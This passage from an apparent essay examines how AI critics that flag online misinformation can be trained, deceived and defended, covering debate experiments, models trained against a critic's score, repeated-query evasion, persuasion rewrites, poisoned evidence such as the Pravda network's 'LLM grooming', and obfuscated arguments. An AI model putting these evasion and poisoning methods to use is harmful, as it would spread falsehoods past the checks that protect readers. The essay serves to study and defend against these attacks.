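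McAleese and colleagues saw that the bugs their contractors planted differed a lot from natural ones. That is a good reason to try their suggestion of training models to insert subtle errors that look more like a model's own. McAleese and Leike, who both worked on that paper, also published the sneaky prover paper with Kirchner and others in the same month, July 2024.

A model trained to produce convincing false reasoning is probably most useful once a critic has become good at catching ordinary mistakes, because it can keep adapting to the critic without the human effort that contractors put into each bug. Labeled natural errors and a cooperative model may be enough for honest mistakes, which are presumably a large part of online misinformation, but people who deliberately write to evade the critic are a harder problem.

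### Letting two models argue

Debate offers a way to train critics without labeled errors, because each of the two models can win by exposing the other's mistakes. In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran a tiny experiment in which a small classifier judged images of handwritten digits from only six pixels each. Its accuracy was 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

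Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose an answer. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without any help. AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without any help.

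When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, without telling them which answers were right, the judges became more accurate. Kirchner's prover, by contrast, gradually became less truthful when trained only to convince. The main difference is that each debater had an opponent. If one misrepresents the story, the other can easily expose it, because both can quote from the text and the judge can see that the quotations are genuine. The open web has no single agreed text, and each side can find real pages to quote.

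*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested debate on real, disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, where judges already have strong opinions. Judges were more accurate after watching two AIs argue than after talking to a single AI adviser, by 4% to 10% depending on the topic. On COVID-19, accuracy rose by 15.2% for people with mainstream views but only 4.7% for sceptics, the group it is most important for a critic of misinformation to reach.

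Such experiments also compare debate with a rather weak baseline. Typically, as Recchia and colleagues describe, a single adviser argues for a randomly chosen answer, right or wrong. Debate can look good just because it keeps the judge from hearing only a liar. A fairer baseline for online use would be a single model that tries to tell the truth, like the chatbots that already check claims.

In the longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues also object that debate may reward the answer that is easier to defend over the one that is more likely to be true. Someone with long experience of doctored photographs may be fairly sure that an image is fake and still struggle to say why. A debater in that position might have a better chance of winning by arguing that the image is real. The problem should be worst where judgment depends on recognising patterns, and it may grow as the questions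 get harder.

### When the experts disagree

All the tests so far have right answers, but many important claims online don't, or don't yet, such as the claim that a new policy will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured models on a task of this kind, in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. At first they agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. For the final test, they also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points.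 That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that an expert would match the recorded choice 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other 18 models were not clearly better than chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. With 19 models taking a test of only 92 questions, one could reach 60% partly by luck. But Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to think longer, and improved by a similar amount when it scored one proposal at a time, so it probably has some real ability.

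The models made mistakes that also occur in other kinds of judging. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, though there were only 18 such pairs. A critic with this bias would overrate an online answer that addresses the question neatly but is wrong.

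A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that the researchers who judged the proposals didn't have enough resources to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes for the first round of 15 proposals, or six minutes each. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements with rushed judges. This is a problem for training as well as testing, because if experts agree only after discussion, and only on the clearest cases, nobody can be sure that an error planted in any other case is an error.

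The similar-sounding result in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) is more encouraging. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7% on choices that come up in research and engineering tasks. The test counts an answer as correct only if the model picks the right option whichever of the two comes first, so random guessing would score about 25%, not 50%.

A newer model doesn't necessarily do better on the safety proposals. Claude Opus 5 came out after Fable 5, but its score in the test by Baig and colleagues was not clearly better than chance. Models have become much better at mathematics and programming, where training can reward right answers, but that has not yet made them reliable judges of work that has no answer key.

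## Can a model trained against the critic defeat it?

A model trained against the critic can probably defeat it if the critic never changes and the model can query it without limit. A critic that keeps learning, and that outsiders can query only a limited number of times, is much harder to defeat. But instead of training against the critic, an attacker can corrupt the evidence it searches.

### The critic's score as a reward

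If a critic returns a score, that score can serve as the reward for training a model to deceive the critic, as the verifier's score did for the sneaky prover. A propagandist would submit many versions of a false story to the critic and train a model to write more like the ones that scored best. The propagandist would not need to know how the critic reaches its scores.

Defenders already use this method to improve their own detectors. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a generator that is rewarded for false answers that are hard for a detector to catch, and the detector then trains on those answers. With only that reward, the generator learned to write correct answers, which earned the reward because the detector didn't flag them as false. The researchers had to add a penalty to stop this.

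A model trained only against a good critic would therefore learn to tell the truth. To get lies, someone has to add a second test that checks that the text is still false. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) describes one, in which another model confirms that each rewritten news story contradicts the original. A propagandist could copy this test, or skip it and settle for misleading readers with true statements.

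The same paper explains why training a model against a better critic makes the model better at writing convincing falsehoods. A model trained against a critic that can't consult outside sources can learn only to keep its story consistent or to exploit gaps in what the critic learned in training. If the critic searches for evidence, the model can learn to write stories that survive cross-checking.

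Written criticism may help a liar more than a bare score does. In *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model turned real news articles into false ones over five rounds. After each round, it received a list of suspicious words, the reasons the detector had caught the article, and suggestions for the next attempt. Without this feedback, the detector trained on the articles scored 1.6 to 3 points lower, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The feedback apparently led to fakes that were more useful to train on, but this is indirect evidence that it helps a liar, because the researchers measured the detector's skill and not how many fakes got past it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), also describes an attack that uses a fact-checker's explanations to decide what false evidence to create.

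### Fifty tries

A liar may not need to train anything. Suppose a critic misses 5% of false texts, and each miss is independent of the others. If someone submits 50 variants of a text, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

The chance is 23% with five variants and 40% with ten. Even a critic that missed 1% of false texts would let through at least one of 50 variants 39% of the time.

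Real misses aren't independent, because all the variants make the same false claim. If the critic has found a document that refutes the claim, it may reject every variant, and if no such document is online, it may accept most of them. Suppose it misses 41% of variants for one claim in ten and 1% for the rest. Its average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance of getting at least one of 50 variants past it falls to 46% for a randomly chosen claim. Liars don't choose their claims at random, though, and they would learn from repeated tries where the critic is weak. They can also use the result of each try to improve the next variant, which raises the chance again.

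Rewriting can make a text harder to catch even without feedback from a critic. In an early experiment in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023), ten people recognised 41% of human-written false news items, but only 24% of items that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound more convincing.

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much being able to query a checker helps an attacker. They had a small model rewrite claims with 15 common rhetorical techniques, and gave the fact-checking model the correct evidence from Wikipedia each time. The table covers false claims that the checker had rejected in their original wording.

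| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after a random rewrite | 7.0% | 3.9% |
| Accepted after the most effective of 15 rewrites | 75.9% | 43.4% |
| What the formula for independent misses predicts | 66% | 45% |

The formula is nearly right for the second collection and too low for the first. It can be too low partly because some techniques worked much better than others, and 15 unequal chances give a higher overall probability than 15 equal ones with the same average.

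These models were small, so a current commercial model would probably do better. The experiment also shows how much the checker benefits from evidence. Without any, it accepted more than 30% of the false claims after a random rewrite.

True claims fared worse. After a random rewrite, the checker with evidence rejected 39% of the true claims in one collection and 45% in the other. Such a checker would flag many accurate posts because of their tone. Someone who wanted to discredit it could provoke these mistakes, which may be easier than getting it to accept a false claim.

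### What the defender can do

Liu and colleagues counted 53 published attacks on automated fact-checkers and found defences aimed at only 13 of them. Some of the other 40 may no longer work, since many of the tests used models that are now old. But researchers have put more effort into breaking fact-checkers than into protecting them.

The obvious defence is to retrain the critic on the text it failed to catch. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, detectors that searched for evidence and trained against an adapting writer scored between 74 and 76, compared with 68 to 71 for detectors that trained round by round against a writer that never changed. The advantage was smaller on articles by OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant, which none of the detectors had trained on, with scores of about 69 compared with 63 to 67. The skill therefore isn't limited to the writer they trained against. However, a score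 of 69 still leaves many mistakes, and the researchers did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance.

Researchers in a laboratory know which of their articles are false, but a platform learns that its critic has missed a lie only when a reader, journalist or professional fact-checker notices it. Retraining the critic therefore depends on people continuing to check some of what it approves.

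Another defence is to use several critics. The table shows how well three could do if each missed 5% of false texts, wrongly flagged 5% of true ones, and made its mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | True texts wrongly flagged | False texts missed | Chance that one of 50 variants passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 5% | 5% | 92% |
| Flag if any of three objects | 14% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
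| Flag if at least two of three object | 0.7% | 0.7% | 31% |

The second rule nearly stops the liar but wrongly flags one true text in seven, which would be too many when most claims are true. The third rule does better than a single critic in every column, but its critics have to differ from each other. Three versions of one base model would probably miss many of the same texts, as the proof checker in *QED* missed flaws in proofs written by the same model. A better combination would be a model that searches the web, one that compares claims with past fact-checks, and a human rater.

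Limiting an attacker to five queries instead of 50 lowers the chance of success in the simple example from 92% to 23%. Ma and colleagues recommend query limits, along with logs and human review, for anyone who uses their method to test a detector. Logs are useful because 50 versions of the same false story from one customer look suspicious even if the last version passes. An attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, but then has to create and pay for those accounts.

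### Judging the account as well as the text

An account's behaviour may reveal a lie even when the wording is convincing. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, studied this with records of 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had exposed. They built simulated accounts that imitated the real ones, choosing the emotion of each post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait. A detector read each account's history and decided whether to flag the account, pass it or keep watching. They then trained the accounts and the detector against each other in turn.

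A detector trained only on the exposed campaigns missed 43% of the accounts that had learned to adapt. After training on adaptive accounts, from the easiest to the hardest, it missed 15%, and its false alarm rate stayed about the same. The researchers then froze this detector and trained new accounts to evade it. It missed 18% to 23% of these accounts, which was somewhat worse, but it still caught most of them.

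In the same study, accounts trained only to attract attention generally became easier to catch. They learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, as many of the exposed campaigns had. A propagandist who wants to reach people therefore has some trouble hiding. But accounts that learned to attract attention before they learned to evade kept much of their advantage, so the two goals don't fully conflict. The study also used a model to predict attention rather than measuring real people's responses, and the campaigns date from 2018 to 2021.

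Account behaviour is not evidence of whether a claim is true. A critic that relied on it would miss lies from well-known politicians and might flag honest people who post a lot. Account behaviour is more useful for deciding which posts to check more closely.

### Should the critic be public?

Anyone who downloads a critic can query it privately and without limit, and can study its internal workings. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested fact-checkers against attackers with full access to the model that gives the verdict, although powerful open models make such attacks realistic.

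Still, there are good reasons to publish a critic. Outsiders can test it for political bias, smaller platforms can use it, and readers can run it privately on their own devices. Researchers can find its weaknesses and report them. People would rightly find it hard to trust a secret critic that labels what millions of people say.

Keeping the critic secret also protects it less than it seems to, because anyone can post a false claim from a throwaway account and see whether a note appears. A propagandist can also practise on an open critic and hope the results carry over to the private one. This seems plausible, because Leite and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the three fact-checking models they tested, but they did not test whether a text chosen to fool one model would fool the others.

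The best compromise is probably to publish the method, the test results and a record of every verdict, while keeping the current version's weights private and letting independent researchers examine them. The operator could release older versions as it replaces them. The critic should show its reasons and sources because readers need them, even if they also help liars a little. It should leave out scores to two decimal places, which readers don't need and which are mainly useful to someone training a model against the critic.

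Forethought suggests that writers run a critic on their own drafts. This would help honest writers fix mistakes, but it would also let dishonest ones practise getting past the critic as often as they like. To reduce this risk, the drafting tool could have a daily usage limit and use a different, weaker critic than the one that checks published posts.

### Poisoned evidence

A critic that searches for evidence can be only as reliable as the evidence it finds. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) used Grover, a 2019 fake-news generator, to write ten articles supporting each claim in a test. Every claim was either false or impossible to settle from the real evidence. They then added the articles to the collection that fact-checking systems searched.

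Adding fake articles written by the language model Grover to the evidence lowered one fact-checking system's accuracy from 73% to 29%, and to 35% even when the system could receive only one false sentence. The most resistant of the three systems fell from 76% to 52%. Accuracy fell most on claims that the real evidence couldn't settle, because nothing contradicted the fakes. Adding 74 million real web documents, some of them presumably wrong, lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. Few of those documents addressed the exact claim being checked, whereas Grover's articles were written to address it.

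Du and colleagues acknowledge that their test favored the attacker. The generator saw the exact wording of each claim, and the researchers assumed that the search would find the fakes. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) objects more generally that such attacks often require more control over the sources than an attacker can easily get when a checker searches the open web. But a propagandist who invents a claim knows its wording and can publish the false evidence first.

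The Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian disinformation, appears to be trying to get that control through volume. It publishes millions of articles a year, according to *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* (Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus, 2025). The paper uses the term "LLM grooming" for filling the web with false stories so that language models will repeat them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time, as reported in Pepik Hipik's *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (2026).

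Freuden and colleagues ran a much smaller test, with seven questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o cited the network in five answers and its reasoning model o3 in two. When asked about the network, both described it as unreliable. They did worse on subjects with little coverage. GPT-4o did not cite the network when it rejected the well-known lie that the killings in Bucha were staged, but did cite it on a less famous missile strike in Sumy.

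Those models are old now, but audits in 2026 found similar problems in newer ones. The think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported the claims and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a harder test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. GDI, an organisation that rates the disinformation risk of news sites, chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream media hardly cover. Claude repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. These figures include answers that repeated a claim to question it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers) and Mistral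 in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. GDI says it had not. Mistral gave one answer that it had and another that there was no evidence for it. Claude gave the Russian defence ministry's claim, but added that all its sources were Russian state media and that it had found no independent confirmation. A critic should include a similar warning when every source for a claim leads back to the same government. But as the fact-checking contests showed, automated systems are poor at recognising when they lack enough evidence.

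GDI also tried blocking 191 known propaganda sites. Those sites appeared in Claude's search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and only one with it, yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 and 13). Other sites may have repeated the same stories, though the sample is too small to prove that blocking doesn't help. A blocklist also has to keep up with new sites. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency, which planned sites that look like Wikipedia to influence search engines and chatbots. The agency built at least three before the hosting company blocked them. A separate plan for Germany called for about 200,000 pages.

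Forethought's provenance tracing would be a better defence, because it would show when a hundred pages copy one press release. For a new claim, a critic could also give more weight to pages from established outlets, though it would then sometimes ignore a small local newspaper that reported the story first.

### Arguments too long to check

A liar with honest sources can still use an obfuscated argument, in which even an expert who knows the conclusion is wrong can't find the false step. In 2020, researchers had people debate physics problems in front of judges and found that a dishonest debater could often construct such an argument.

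Arithmetic provides a neater example. Take a number with hundreds of digits that nobody has managed to factor, although a standard test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and picks some number X for a two-step argument:

1. The number has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor between X and its own square root.

If both steps were true, the number would be prime. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but may not be able to tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can divide each step into smaller ones, so that any single step is very likely to be true. If one of 100 steps is false and the judge checks ten at random, the judge has only a 10% chance of finding it.

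It would be a mistake to reject every long argument in which the critic suspects an error but can't find it. Some true conclusions need long arguments, and a dishonest critic can always claim that a sound argument has a flaw somewhere. The judge would find it hard to tell that claim from an honest critic's suspicion.

Checking every step solves the problem if the argument is short enough. Computers make this easier, but not necessarily reliable. A critic that wrongly objects to 5% of true steps would raise about five false objections to a sound argument of 100 steps. Another approach is to trust only arguments whose conclusions would still hold if a few parts were wrong. Ten independent studies that reach the same conclusion are safer to rely on than a chain of ten steps, because one bad study doesn't invalidate the others.

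A more recent, theoretical reply is "prover-estimator debate", which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025. One model divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each of them is to be true. The first model then tries to show that the estimates are wrong. An honest estimator doesn't have to find the false step, because it can spread its doubt over all the steps that might be false. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent. One assumption is that the answer doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates, which rules out some arguments. The result is about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show that trained models would behave this way.

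A critic of online claims can often check the conclusion directly. If hospital records show that asthma hasn't increased, the critic doesn't need to find the bad step in a long statistical argument that air filters cause asthma. This doesn't work for predictions, or for claims about causes when the records are missing. Obfuscated arguments are too long for most social media posts, but they are a more serious threat in fake research papers and policy reports, whose readers expect a long argument and may not check it.

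### What decides the balance?

*VEX-Bench* estimates that a false article costs about 1.5 cents to write and 18 cents to check. But a liar who wants to be sure an article will pass must also pay to check each attempt. If a comparable critic misses 5% of false texts independently, the liar needs 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of about $3.90, while the defender pays 18 cents to check the article once. The liar's cost is still trivial for an operation with a budget of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so query limits are a bigger obstacle than price. A free critic that anyone can download removes both obstacles.

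A model can reword a story in seconds, while retraining a critic takes much longer. But the critic doesn't have to learn every wording. Once someone has refuted the claim, a system that matches new posts to past fact-checks can catch many of the variants immediately, and the liar then needs a new claim and new evidence for it.

A false post that gets past the critic won't necessarily reach many people. Most of the propaganda in OpenAI's reports reached very few, and people seem less likely to share a false claim than to believe it. A platform can therefore check a post again when it reaches 1,000 readers and again at 10,000, using a stronger critic each time, so that a lie that passed the first check faces harder ones as it spreads.

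By then, some people would already have read it. Suppose a post gets half of all its views in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. The table shows how many of its views would come after a note appeared.

| When the note appears | Share of views with the note |
|---|---|
| With the post | 100% |
| After 1 hour | 89% |
| After 6 hours | 50% |
| After 24 hours | 6% |

With these numbers, a critic that catches 70% of false posts immediately would warn more than ten times as many readers as a perfect one that takes a day. But every reader would also see its mistakes, and it would have to work in the first hours after an event, when reliable evidence is scarce and planted pages may be the only ones it can find.
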